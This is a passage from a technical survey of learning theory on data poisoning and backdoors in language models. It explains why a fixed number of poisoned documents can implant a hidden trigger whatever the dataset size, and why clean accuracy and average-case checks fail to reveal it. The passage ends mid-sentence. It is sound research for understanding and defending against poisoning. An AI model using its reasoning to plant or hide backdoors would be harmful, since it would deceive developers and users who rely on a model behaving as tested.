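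Hardt and colleagues do not discuss backdoors, and they wanted a bound that vanishes as n grows. But their formula shows how a law based on the number of poisoned examples can be compatible with stability theory. The ratio T/n is the average number of times training uses each example. If developers fix the number of passes, each poisoned example gets the same number of steps regardless of dataset size, and the convex bound does not depend on n. If they instead fix the number of steps, as Lelle did with 200, adding clean data leaves fewer steps for each poisoned example, and the bound is again proportional to 1/n.

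The toy backdoor can be solved exactly here too. Clean examples don't change the weight u. With the same squared loss, each poisoned example moves u towards 1 by 2α of the remaining distance, so after one pass with k poisoned examples, u = 1 − (1 − 2α)ᵏ. With α = 0.005, u is 0.63 after 100 poisoned examples and 0.92 after 250, at any n. Exact minimisation with a fixed λ gave a fraction law for the same poisoned data and loss, so the difference comes entirely from the algorithm.

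Strong convexity brings the 1/n back by shrinking the effects of earlier steps. The recursion in Hardt and colleagues' proof yields a single formula that covers both regimes for one pass:

ε ≤ (2L²/(γn)) · (1 − (1 − αγ)ⁿ)

The bound is nearly 2αL², which does not depend on n, while n is well below 1/(αγ), and nearly 2L²/(γn) once n is far above it. If α and γ are both 0.001, the transition comes at about a million steps. With 100,000 examples the bound is still 95% of 2αL², and with 100 million it is 1%. A poison count that stays nearly constant over a twentyfold or hundredfold range of data could therefore reflect the flat part of such a curve, with dilution starting at larger n.

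This formula averages over the order of the examples. A poisoned example that comes last keeps its full effect of up to 2αL², even under strong convexity. The 1/n factor comes from the small chance of a late position, so it would not limit an attacker who could control the order.

Some of the fine-tuning experiments closely match the conditions of the one-pass calculation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama for one pass, with a constant learning rate and a fixed batch size of 32, while the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The bound is also right that fewer poisoned examples are needed at a higher learning rate. In the bound, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate α lowers the minimum poison count by a factor of 16, and in the GPT-3.5-turbo runs the observed threshold fell from 90 to 20, a factor of 4.5. The main mismatch is that the calculation assumes a convex loss, and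 a language model's loss is not convex in its parameters.

### Batches and Adam

Real training averages the gradients of b examples before each step. Replacing one example changes one batch, and changes its average gradient by at most 2L/b. For a convex loss, the one-pass bound becomes 2αL²/b. This still doesn't depend on n if developers keep α and b fixed. If they use larger batches for larger datasets but keep α fixed, each example loses influence. If they raise α in proportion to b, the two changes cancel. If every batch contains the whole dataset and the number of steps T is fixed, the bound is 2αL²T/n, so a fixed number of poisoned examples loses influence as the dataset grows.

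Attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. The stability bound does not account for batching, since it puts the same limit on the combined effect of ten poisoned examples whether or not they share a batch.

Adam, the optimiser that developers most often use for language models, might account for part of the effect. For each parameter, it divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If a batch contains ten times as much poison, the gradient on the affected parameters may be ten times larger, but the divisor grows too, so the step grows much less than tenfold. No experiment seems to have tested this explanation on its own.

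The same division can amplify the effect of rare triggers. Some parameters are affected only by triggered text, such as the input representation of a token that occurs nowhere else. The running averages for such a parameter are close to zero when a poisoned example arrives. With common settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95), one isolated gradient of any size then moves the parameter by a total of about 6α over the following steps, whereas plain gradient descent would move it in proportion to the gradient. A poisoned example with a small gradient can therefore still have a substantial effect on the parameter, and the size of that effect does not depend on n.

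The convex proof also fails for Adam. Once two runs have seen different data, their running averages differ, so they apply different update rules even when they draw the same example. A step on that example is then not guaranteed to keep the runs from moving apart. The one-pass bound therefore holds for plain gradient descent and is at best an analogy for Adam.

Hardt and colleagues consider several other common techniques. Limiting the length of gradients caps L, and dropout, which sets a random part of each update to zero, reduces L by a constant factor. Averaging the parameters over training halves the convex bound. None of these changes how the bound depends on n. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, can change this because it adds curvature to the loss. For a convex loss, any amount of weight decay makes the objective strongly convex. For a non-convex loss,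 the proof gives contraction only if the decay rate exceeds s, the smoothness constant.

### Non-convex losses

Where a loss curves downwards, two nearby runs can separate even when they draw the same example, like balls on either side of a ridge. A shared step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + αs. With a fixed step size, the growth recursion then gives

ε ≤ (2L²/(sn)) · ((1 + αs)ᵀ − 1)

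With α = 0.01 and s = 1, ten thousand steps multiply an early difference by as much as 10⁴³. The bound still has n in its denominator, but n is negligible next to that factor.

To obtain a useful result, Hardt and colleagues let the step size shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the steps. They also assume a loss between 0 and 1. Their proof uses the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the example on which they differ. The chance of reaching it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it comes later, the steps have already become short. Choosing t₀ to balance the two risks gives a bound that, apart from constants, is

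ε ≲ T^(q/(q+1)) / n, where q = sc

For one pass this is n^(−1/(q+1)). If q is 1, influence falls at least as fast as 1/√n, so the poison count needed for an attack must grow at least as fast as √n. The GPT-3.5-turbo results rule out growth that fast. They do not contradict the theorem, though, because its step-size schedule is far from normal practice. By the millionth step, the step size would be a millionth of its starting value. The theorem also does not cover the constant learning rate used in the Llama experiments.

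| Loss | Step size | Bound on ε after T steps | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | fixed α | 2αL²T/n | 2αL², no n |
| Strongly convex | fixed α | 2L²/(γn) | falls as 1/n for large n |
| Non-convex | at most c/t | order T^(q/(q+1))/n | order n^(−1/(q+1)) |
| Non-convex | fixed α | (2L²/(sn)) · ((1 + αs)ᵀ − 1) | grows exponentially with n |

The smoothness assumption also matters, because many networks contain functions with sharp corners, where the gradient jumps. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) quotes a bound for convex losses without smoothness, with an additional term of order αL²√T. After one pass over the data, this term grows as √n, so the bound allows one example more influence as the dataset grows.

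### Are the bounds too loose to matter?

In the convex case, a better proof could not replace 2αL² with a bound that falls as 1/n. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed smooth convex losses and pairs of training sets for which the influence of one example reaches the bound of Hardt and colleagues, up to a constant factor. They did the same for strongly convex losses. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) shows more generally that, with small enough steps of size α, any method that relies on gradients must have an instability of at least order LαT/n. After one pass, T = n, so that quantity no longer depends on n.

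The construction by Zhang and colleagues closely resembles a backdoor, although they do not mention one. They place the changed example in a direction at right angles to all the others, so no other example pushes the parameters along it. In their formula, a shared step multiplies the existing difference by 1 − αh, where h is the curvature in that direction. If h is zero, the full effect of the changed example lasts to the end of training. A trigger that never occurs in clean text puts the attacker in much the same position. An attacker would therefore choose roughly this worst case for stability, even though a theorist might dismiss it as contrived.

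The same paper finds that with a fixed step size and a non-convex loss, influence can grow exponentially with the number of steps, though the loss in that construction has no upper limit. With a bounded loss, the difference would reach the maximum, so the exponential bound is correct but cannot rule anything out.

*Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers* (2022) makes the failure easier to see with a smaller problem, which has one parameter between 0 and 4 and two kinds of training example. Examples of the first kind always pull the parameter towards 1. Those of the second kind pull it towards 1 if it is below 2 and towards 3 if it is above. If training starts above 2 and every example is of the second kind, the parameter settles at 3. If one example of the first kind is added, then given enough steps it will be drawn enough times in a row to pull the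 parameter below 2. Both kinds then pull the parameter towards 1, so one example can change the result from 3 to 1 however large n is. The number of steps required may be enormous, so the problem illustrates what the definition of uniform stability requires more than it models actual training.

Recent work has extended stability bounds to some deep networks. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) uses uniform stability to analyse networks trained with the stochastic Gauss-Newton method, which uses curvature as well as slope. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) replaces worst-case constants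 with calculated ones by combining stability with Abstract Gradient Training, which carries guaranteed limits on the gradients through the network during training. No one appears to have published a useful uniform-stability bound for transformers, the networks behind current language models, when they are trained with Adam at the scale of the pretraining experiments.

### What an upper bound can explain

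Even a perfectly tight bound of 2αL²k only limits the effect of k poisoned examples, and is compatible with their having no effect at all. The theory therefore allows a backdoor at 250 documents, but it equally allows the attack to fail at 250,000. It does not predict k*, the smallest number of poisoned examples at which an attack works. It also does not explain why success rises so steeply near k*, since the bound grows linearly with k.

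Uniform stability is more useful as a test of assumptions. If a training procedure satisfied the strongly convex theorem with constants that made 2L²k/(γn) small, a backdoor with k examples could not work. Backdoors do work, so either the theorem does not apply to these models or its constants make the bound too large to help at the dataset sizes tested. Based on the one-pass calculation, a plausible weak point is the assumption that later training shrinks the effect of earlier examples in every direction.

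Experimenters could test this by training only the final linear layer of a frozen network on poisoned data. With the standard classification loss and plain gradient descent, this is a convex problem, so the bound applies directly. They could keep the number of passes fixed and increase the clean data a thousandfold, once with weight decay and once without. If the one-pass account is right, a rare trigger should keep working without weight decay, but with weight decay it should weaken once n exceeds 1/(αγ). The poisoning experiments described earlier trained more than a final layer, so they do not settle whether this account is right.

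A second objection is that poisoning does not change the uniform-stability bound, as Wang and colleagues prove. A step on a poisoned example is still a gradient step with the same loss function, and the constants in the bound already cover every possible example. The bound therefore cannot be used to distinguish a poisoned run from a clean one. They see this as a reason to prefer bounds that depend on the data.

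They have a good case for the generalisation gap, which is what they study. Their attacker also alters every training example slightly, which is a different threat from a few inserted documents. But the k-step argument needs a bound that doesn't depend on the data, because it passes through k partly poisoned training sets and the same ε must hold for all of them. A bound that depended on the clean distribution would have to be proved again for each set.

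### When poisoning does change the bound

Poisoning can alter stability if the algorithm reacts to suspicious data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies training that a central server divides among n workers, f of which misbehave. Each honest worker holds m examples. A poisoned worker follows the procedure but trains on data that an attacker chose in advance. A Byzantine worker can send the server anything and can adapt its messages to what the other workers send.

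The server defends itself by averaging only the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. For convex losses with gradients no longer than L, Boudou and colleagues prove that the uniform stability of this procedure under poisoning is at most

2αL²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m))

The second term is the usual effect of one example among all the honest data. The first is new, and they show that it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. When at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, the term corresponding to the first is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)). If 7 of 15 workers are Byzantine, this is about 2.6, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.9 for poisoning.

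The extra instability comes from the defence. The paper's simplest case has three workers. The first sends a gradient of 0, the second sends −L, and the third, which is poisoned, sends slightly less than L. The server averages the closest pair, which is the first and third. If one of the first worker's examples is changed so that the worker's gradient becomes slightly negative, the first and second become the closest pair, and the model moves in the opposite direction at every step. Plain averaging would have changed only slightly, because it always uses all three gradients.

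With f fixed, f/(n − f) shrinks as more honest workers join, so dilution helps in this setting. Each new worker adds a gradient to every step, which has the same effect as enlarging the batch. A language model that trains on more documents with the same batch size doesn't get this benefit. These theorems also define stability by changing only the honest workers' examples while the poisoned data stay fixed. The bounds therefore limit how much poison can magnify the influence of an honest example, but they don't limit what the model learns from the poison.

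## Average stability: why clean accuracy survives and the backdoor goes unseen

Although large language models fail uniform stability on triggered inputs, poisoned models score about as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs. Stability notions that average over test inputs or training sets can explain this, but the averaging also makes them insensitive to the backdoor.

### What average stability guarantees

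On-average-replace-one stability is equivalent to a small expected gap between population and empirical risk, so we can estimate it by comparing loss on training text with loss on new text. A training procedure is stable in this sense if its models do nearly as well on new text as on their training text, regardless of how they react to a trigger.

A small gap does not make a model good, since a learner that always returns the same model has no gap at all. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if the learner's empirical risk is also within ε of the lowest any available model can reach on the training set, its population risk is on average within ε + β of the best available. This holds because the best model's empirical risk equals its population risk on average, the learner's empirical risk exceeds the best model's by at most ε, and moving from training examples to fresh ones adds at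 most β.

They also prove a converse under stronger conditions. If the loss is bounded and, for every distribution D, the learner approaches both the lowest empirical risk and the best population risk as n grows, then the learner is stable on average for every D. Meeting these conditions on a single distribution is not enough. In one of their counterexamples, a model is a finite list of numbers, and its loss is 0 on numbers in the list and 1 on all others. If D is a continuous distribution over an interval, every list has a population risk of 1. A learner that memorises the training set therefore achieves the best possible population risk, but its training loss is 0, so the gap between training and test loss is 1, the largest possible.

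Because the definition keeps the signs of the changes, they can cancel, so even a learner that is very sensitive to single examples can satisfy it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a variant of the earlier rule that guesses the more common of zeros and ones. When the split is close, the variant guesses 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing one 0 to a 1 then reverses the guess, and with fair coin flips the split is close at least half the time for any n. The learner is still stable on average because, with only two possible guesses, its training loss is always a good estimate of its population loss.

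Average stability does not require this jumpiness, either. The proof that any learnable problem has a stable learner uses one that trains on only √n of its n examples, chosen at random. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the expected loss on any input by at most 1/√n, the chance that the learner picks that example. Given 100 million documents, it would train on 10,000, and the chance that these included any of 250 poisoned ones would be at most 2.5%. The learner resists the attack only because it ignores nearly all of its data.

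### Why clean accuracy barely moves

Error stability gives the most direct explanation of stealth, because it limits the change in average loss for every training set, including a poisoned one. If k documents are poisoned, the average loss changes by at most kβ, by the same one-at-a-time argument as for uniform stability. If β is 1/n, 250 documents among 155 million change an average loss between 0 and 1 by less than 0.000002. No one appears to have proved error stability of this strength for language models, but the small changes in poisoned models' benchmark scores are compatible with it.

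If β = c/n for a constant c, the limit kβ is c times the poison fraction. Stealth would then depend on the fraction of poisoned examples, even though success depends on their number. The results of *SilentCall* fit this. Its attacker needed enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor but no more than there were clean ones, or the behaviour would spread to ordinary prompts. The range that met both conditions was very narrow with 795 clean examples, but with 3,181 it ran from about 1,000 to about 3,000 poisoned ones. If the minimum needed to install the backdoor stays the same as the dataset grows, adding clean data makes a backdoor easier to hide.

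Error stability limits only how much accuracy changes, and the accuracy may be poor to begin with. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2013) describes a learner whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and whose labels are 1 and −1. Within a distance d of a training example, it predicts that example's label, where d is much less than 1/n and n is the number of training examples. Everywhere else it predicts 1. Replacing one example changes its predictions on a region of length at most 4d, so its error stability is excellent. But it misclassifies almost every new case labelled −1, even though it classifies every training example correctly. An attacker can also set its prediction at any chosen point with one example, however large n is.

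A developer who compares training loss with loss on fresh data may see nothing unusual in a poisoned model. For distributed training, Boudou and colleagues prove that if changing one honest example never changes the expected loss by more than ε, the expected gap between training and test loss on honest data is at most ε, even when some workers hold poisoned data.

### Two averages, each enough to hide a trigger

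Kutin and Niyogi's weak hypothesis stability joins the five definitions given earlier and relaxes only the requirement on training sets. It allows exceptions for a small share δ of random training sets and replacement examples. In all other cases, the loss on any input may change by at most β. With this addition, the definitions fill a grid.

| | Worst test input | Average test input |
|---|---|---|
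| Every training set | Uniform stability | Error stability |
| Average or typical training sets | Weak hypothesis stability | Hypothesis, pointwise hypothesis and on-average-replace-one stability |

(Pointwise hypothesis stability and on-average-replace-one stability measure the loss at the changed example, which counts as an average input because it is also a draw from D.)

Error stability does not rule out a backdoor because triggered inputs have almost no weight in the average loss. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible strings of ten letters. If the attacker chose one of these and it appeared in one ordinary input in 10¹⁴, completely changing the model's behaviour on those inputs would alter the average loss by at most 10⁻¹⁴. Error stability of 1/n could rule out such a change only if the training set had more than 10¹⁴ documents.

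Weak hypothesis stability covers triggered inputs, but it allows the stability bound to fail with probability δ over random training sets, and poisoned training sets can fall within that exception. If one ordinary document in 10¹⁴ contained the trigger string, the chance that 100 million random documents included at least 250 containing it would be below 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁰. Any δ that one could hope to prove for a practical learner is large enough to exempt such training sets.

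One of Kutin and Niyogi's examples is a learner with exactly this weakness, although they do not consider attacks. It trains on strings labelled as inside or outside some finite language and returns the list of strings labelled "inside". Once the training set contains every string of the language at least twice, swapping one correctly labelled example for another does not change the learner's predictions. The chance that some string is missing or appears only once shrinks exponentially with n. But however large n is, an attacker can add any string to the list with one example that falsely labels it "inside".

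### Stability bounds that depend on the data

Uniform-stability bounds use worst-case constants, and researchers have tried to sharpen them with information about the data. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study a close relative of on-average-replace-one stability, for gradient descent that makes at most one pass through the data in random order. For a convex loss and step sizes c/√t, their bound after T steps is, apart from constants,

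ε ≲ √(c(R(w₁) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n

R(w₁) is the population risk at the starting point, R* is the lowest possible risk, and σ measures how much the gradient varies from example to example. After one pass, the first term is of order n^(−3/4) and the second is of order 1/√n. Uniform stability gives a bound of order 1/√n for the same step sizes. A good starting point therefore improves the bound if the gradients vary little. For non-convex losses, the average curvature of the loss near the starting point can similarly replace a worst-case constant.

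Kuzborskij and Lampert point out that no uniform-stability bound could contain terms for the starting risk, the variation of the gradients and the curvature, because it would have to hold for the worst distribution and the worst starting point. Including these terms is useful for bounding ordinary test error. But all three are averages over clean data, so a trigger that never occurs in that data has no effect on them.

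The toy backdoor used earlier, a weight u that acts only when the trigger is present, illustrates the gap. Suppose the rest of the model already fits the clean data perfectly. Training on clean data then changes nothing, so the on-average stability is exactly 0. But with a fixed step size of 0.005, 250 poisoned examples still raise u from 0 to 0.92. Similarly, starting from a well-trained model can make fine-tuning very stable on ordinary inputs without protecting it on triggered ones. Souly and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5-turbo started from such a model.

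### A learner with a backdoor built in

A constructed learner shows how little these notions constrain the attack. The construction starts with any learner that has average stability and error stability of 1/n, and a string that never occurs in clean data. The new learner counts the training examples that pair this string with one particular behaviour. If there are fewer than 250, it returns the original learner's model. Otherwise, it returns the same model, modified so that any input containing the string triggers the behaviour.

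On clean training sets the count is zero, and it stays zero when one ordinary example is swapped for another. The two learners therefore return identical models, generalise equally well and have the same β under every notion in the bottom row of the grid. Their error stability is also the same, because even when a training set contains exactly 250 of the special examples, removing one changes predictions only on inputs that D never produces. But that removal switches off the behaviour on every triggered input, so the uniform stability can be 1 at any n, which is the worst possible value for a loss between 0 and 1. The attack needs 250 examples whether n is a thousand or a billion. Unlike the nonsense-word algorithm described earlier, this learner has both error stability and a sharp threshold.

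The threshold could just as well be 0.1% of the training set, and the attack would then depend on the poison fraction. It could also be infinite, and there would be no backdoor. Average stability and error stability are the same in all three cases, so a theorem that assumes only these kinds of stability can neither predict nor rule out a law based on the poison count.

Nearest-neighbour rules, a standard method, have much the same property as this learner. For a rule that takes a majority vote among the j closest training examples, Bousquet and Elisseeff cite a hypothesis stability of at most (4/n)√(j/2π), which is 4.8/n for nine neighbours. Its uniform stability is no better than the trivial bound. Suppose the trigger changes a feature that is always zero in clean data, by enough to put every triggered input farther from every clean input than any two clean inputs are from each other. The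 poisoned examples are then the closest neighbours of every triggered input. With nine neighbours, five poisoned examples are a majority at any n, while four are enough only if a clean neighbour also has the attacker's label.

None of this shows that a language model works the same way. Its training procedure has no built-in counter, and the experiments suggest that its behaviour is less clear-cut. Near the threshold in *SilentCall*, the outcome depended on the random seed. The constructed learner responds to just the exact trigger string, but when Souly and colleagues tested their poisoned Pythia models on inputs that resembled triggered ones, normal behaviour only partly survived.

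### Room outside the data

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a more general account of why such learners exist. They consider classification into two classes, where some available model labels every input correctly. The attacker stamps examples of one class with a trigger that does not change their true class, gives them the other label and adds them to the training set. The learner then returns any available model that makes no errors on the combined data.

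Their central quantity, memorisation capacity, measures the freedom that the learner has left once it has fitted the clean distribution. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs on which the available models can give any combination of answers while agreeing with the correct rule on clean data with probability 1. For an attack, the relevant sets are those that a trigger produces. If the capacity for such sets is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and it needs about

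k = (1/ε)(V + ln(1/δ))

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. Here ε is the failure rate that the attacker accepts on triggered inputs, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way.

The formula does not include the size of the clean dataset. Some available model fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so fitting the clean ones does not require errors on the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples are also a random sample of triggered inputs, so by standard learning theory, a model that makes no errors on enough of them will make few errors on other triggered inputs. The attacker is in effect teaching the model a second task, and the amount of data needed depends only on that task.

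Linear classifiers illustrate the condition. If the clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, and a trigger in the unused dimensions works. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works too, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the clean data. If the clean data reach every part of the space and the models are flat boundaries through a fixed point, the capacity is zero, because any change to the boundary alters the model's answers on some ordinary inputs. Full coverage doesn't guarantee zero capacity for more flexible models, which can reverse their answers at isolated points that a random input has no chance of hitting.

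These linear classifiers also strengthen the conclusion drawn from the constructed learner. Their VC dimension is finite, so a learner that minimises training error over them generalises under every distribution. It is therefore stable on average, by the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but a fixed number of poisoned examples can still implant a backdoor in it. The account is also consistent with the failed trigger in the DNA experiment, whose last block was so common in the clean data that those data largely fixed the model's response to it.

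The theory gets the role of clean data in the language-model experiments roughly right, but the numbers of poisoned examples it gives are far too large. For a linear classifier with 1,000 features, a failure rate of 10% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 10,000 poisoned examples before constants. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so for the models in the pretraining runs the formula would give billions instead of 250, and more for larger models. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a number that is sufficient even for the learner least favourable to the attacker. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) similarly criticises this kind of guarantee because it can require a very large constant number of poisoned examples.

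Requiring zero training error matters even more, because a learner that must fit every training example has to fit the poisoned ones, however small their share. The penalised method in the earlier toy calculation could leave them unfitted, so its backdoor depended on the poison fraction. Manoj and Blum prove a related result for clean data that a linear classifier can separate with a wide margin and a trigger too small to cross that margin. If the learner must keep that margin, it cannot fit a training set with enough poison in it, and the failure reveals the attack. Language models do not reach zero loss on their training text, so this theorem applies to them only by analogy.

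### Generalisation bounds for poisoned data

Ordinary generalisation bounds do not apply once an attacker has altered some of the training examples. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove bounds for this case in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*. Their attacker adds a trigger to a share α of the training images in the target class and leaves all labels unchanged. The bounds hold for any network of a given width and depth, however it was trained, so they do not rely on stability.

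Their bound for clean inputs is

clean error ≤ ((4 − 2α)/(1 − α)) · training error + a term of order 1/√n

When α is 10%, a network with 1% training error has a clean error of at most about 4.2% plus the last term. The proof picks out part of the training set that is still a random sample from D and applies an ordinary bound to it. Like error stability, this result depends on the poison fraction and helps explain why clean accuracy survives.

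Error on triggered inputs is harder to bound, because images from other classes never appear with the trigger during training. Yu and colleagues therefore add three conditions. The trigger must mislead a network trained on clean data, it must look similar whatever image it is added to, and it must act as a shortcut, so that the network responds to it almost regardless of the image. The error on triggered inputs is then at most a sum of terms, the first of which is proportional to the average training loss divided by α.

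Dividing by α makes the bound a poor guide when the poison count is fixed. Suppose there are ten equally large classes and 250 poisoned images. With 100,000 training images, 1/α is 40, but with 100 million it is 40,000, so the average training loss must be a thousand times lower to give the same limit. The term that measures the network's flexibility typically falls only as 1/√n, so dividing it by α makes it grow as √n. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* describes the same weakness in earlier bounds, some of which grow in proportion to n when the poison count is small and constant. In Yu and colleagues' bound, only the sampling error term depends on αn, which is proportional to the poison count and so stays the same as clean data is added.

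## Stability at the input under attack

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the poisoned examples with a particular kind of input in mind. Average stability doesn't account for that choice. Uniform stability does, but it is a stronger condition than ordinary training meets. Prediction stability lies between the two. It holds if, for a random training set and a random test input, an attacker who has seen both can rarely change the prediction on that input by altering a limited number of training examples.

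Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, define it for classifiers. Let A(S)(x) be the label that the model trained on S gives to input x. The attacker replaces up to k of the n examples in S with anything at all, which produces a new training set S′. Prediction stability with failure rate σ means that

Pr over S and x of [A(S′)(x) ≠ A(S)(x) for some S′] ≤ σ

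If we compare the prediction with the correct label y instead, we get the adversarial risk:

Pr over S and (x, y) of [A(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′]

The adversarial risk is at least the larger of the ordinary error rate and the probability in the first formula, and at most their sum. As with average stability, a learner that ignores its data is perfectly stable by this measure, so a useful guarantee also needs low error.

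Hanneke and colleagues name two ways their notion is stronger than classical stability. The attacker can choose which examples to change after seeing the test input, and can change many of them instead of one. They do not list a third difference, which is that the new examples can be anything, whereas the classical notion they have in mind draws the replacement from D. Their notion still averages over the test input, which is drawn at random from D.

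### Training on parts and voting

Several of the learners with proven prediction stability are versions of Deep Partition Aggregation, a method of Levine and Feizi's that Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, restate. It has four steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of several parts, using a fixed function of the example's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
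3. Give the test input to every model and count the labels they return as votes.
4. Return the label with the most votes, using a fixed rule for ties.

An inserted example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on an input, 700 for label A, 250 for B and 50 for C. The attacker does best by turning votes for A into votes for B, and each change narrows the lead of 450 by two. After 224 changes A still leads by 476 to 474, and one more produces a tie. The prediction therefore survives any 224 inserted examples. In general, it survives k insertions if the lead is at least 2k + 1 votes.

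This count is a certificate for that one prediction. Anyone who sees the votes can calculate it without knowing which examples are poisoned. It also applies after an attack. If at most 224 examples came from an attacker, training without them would have given the same answer. A replacement can change two votes, compared with one for an insertion, because the old example and the new one may belong to different parts, so a lead of 450 covers only 112 replacements.

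Ordinary training is the case with a single part. One model casts one vote, and the certificate is zero.

### How much poison the best learner tolerates

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) prove that if k grows more slowly than n, any problem learnable without an attacker remains learnable with one, and the learner can certify nearly all of its predictions against k changes. They assume that some available model labels every clean input correctly.

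The proof splits the data into about √(kn) parts with √(n/k) examples in each. The attacker can affect at most a share √(k/n) of the parts. As k/n shrinks, that share goes to zero and the parts grow, so the models trained on them become accurate. With 250 poisoned documents among 155 million, this split gives about 197,000 parts of 787 documents each. The attacker could affect only 0.13% of the votes, but 787 documents are too few to train a useful language model.

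When k is a fixed share of n, however small, learning can fail completely. Gao and colleagues show this with points on two horizontal circles, one above the other. Points on the upper circle are labeled positive and those on the lower circle negative, and the available classifiers are planes through the point midway between the circles. To attack a target on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane fits the new labels perfectly, so the poisoned training set looks like an honest sample from a different problem. A learner that can solve that other problem must get the target wrong. The attacker can do this for any target, so the adversarial risk approaches 100%.

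Hanneke and colleagues replaced this division into two cases with a formula. Under the same assumption of a perfect available model, the lowest adversarial risk that a learner can guarantee is of order

V · k/n

where V is again the VC dimension of the available models. They prove an upper bound of 42Vk/n and a lower bound of Vk/(32n), which stops rising at 1%.

The upper bound comes from splitting the data into about 7k parts of n/(7k) examples, training a model on each part, and taking a majority vote. The attacker can corrupt at most about a sixth of the parts. A good learner trained on one clean part errs with probability at most 7Vk/n, so the chance that a sixth or more of the clean models err on the same input is at most six times that, or 42Vk/n. Otherwise, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong, and the majority is right.

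The lower bound uses V inputs whose labels are unrelated to one another. One input is common, and each of the others makes up k/(2n) of the data. A rare input occurs about k/2 times in the training set, so the attacker can usually relabel every copy. The learner can then only guess the correct label, because the other inputs give no evidence about it.

The upper bound doesn't contradict the example of the two circles, because the two results concern different learners. The planes in that example have a VC dimension of 3, so the bound limits the error of Hanneke and colleagues' learner to 126 times the poison fraction, which is far below 100% when the fraction is small. Gao and colleagues' impossibility result applies to a learner whose error on clean data goes to zero as n grows. The error of Hanneke and colleagues' learner isn't guaranteed to do so. If k/n is fixed, the learner's parts stay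 the same size as n grows, and it never reliably learns a pattern as rare as the poison, whether the pattern is planted or genuine.

Language models also violate the assumption of a perfect model, because no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Without that assumption, a learner that makes no random choices is vulnerable. Suppose it predicts a coin toss from n past tosses. Its guess must switch at some number of heads, and if the number of heads usually lands near that point, an attacker who can change somewhat more than √n tosses can produce either guess. Hanneke and colleagues prove that such an attacker can force about twice the lowest possible error.

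Randomising the learner removes this obstacle. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that a randomised learner can come within about √(Vk/n) of the lowest possible error, up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better in general. Their learner picks a model at random with only a mild preference for low training loss, so k changes cannot shift the odds very much. Differential privacy uses the same method, and its guarantee for groups of examples is closely related. The square root slows dilution, so halving the attacker's effect takes four times as much clean data instead of twice as much.

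### Why 250 documents still work

These positive results all imply that a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes harmless once n is large enough, but Souly and colleagues found no such trend in pretraining or fine-tuning. At least three features of the theorems could explain the conflict.

The guarantees apply to inputs drawn from D, which practically never include a triggered input. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoor as poisoning combined with a change to the test input, and exclude it from their analysis. The learner with a built-in counter from the previous section is prediction stable if the learner it starts from is, because the 250 special examples change its answers only on inputs that D never produces. Prediction stability as published is therefore compatible with a backdoor at any poison count.

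But ordinary learners can fail on ordinary inputs too, without any trigger. In the two-circle example, suppose the learner returns any plane that fits all the training data, and the attacker flips the labels in two arcs that contain about ten examples each. About 99% of the time, some of those 20 or so relabelled points will lie on each side of the target, and any plane that fits them must also mislabel the target. This works whether n is a thousand or a billion. Gao and colleagues state their result for a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, but for this learner their construction shows that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. With the same data and the same available planes, voting over parts of the data would make 20 changes harmless once n is large. The theorems show that a robust learner exists, but ordinary training is not that learner.

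Gao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. On real datasets, methods with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler ones. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard ways to discourage a close fit to the data, did not help.

For a large language model, even the robust learner comes with no usable promise. With about 10¹⁰ parameters, V is at least of that order, so take it to be 10¹⁰. The largest model of Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if a document averages 1,000 tokens. (The earlier figure of 155 million assumed the length of the poisoned documents, and makes the bound worse.) Then

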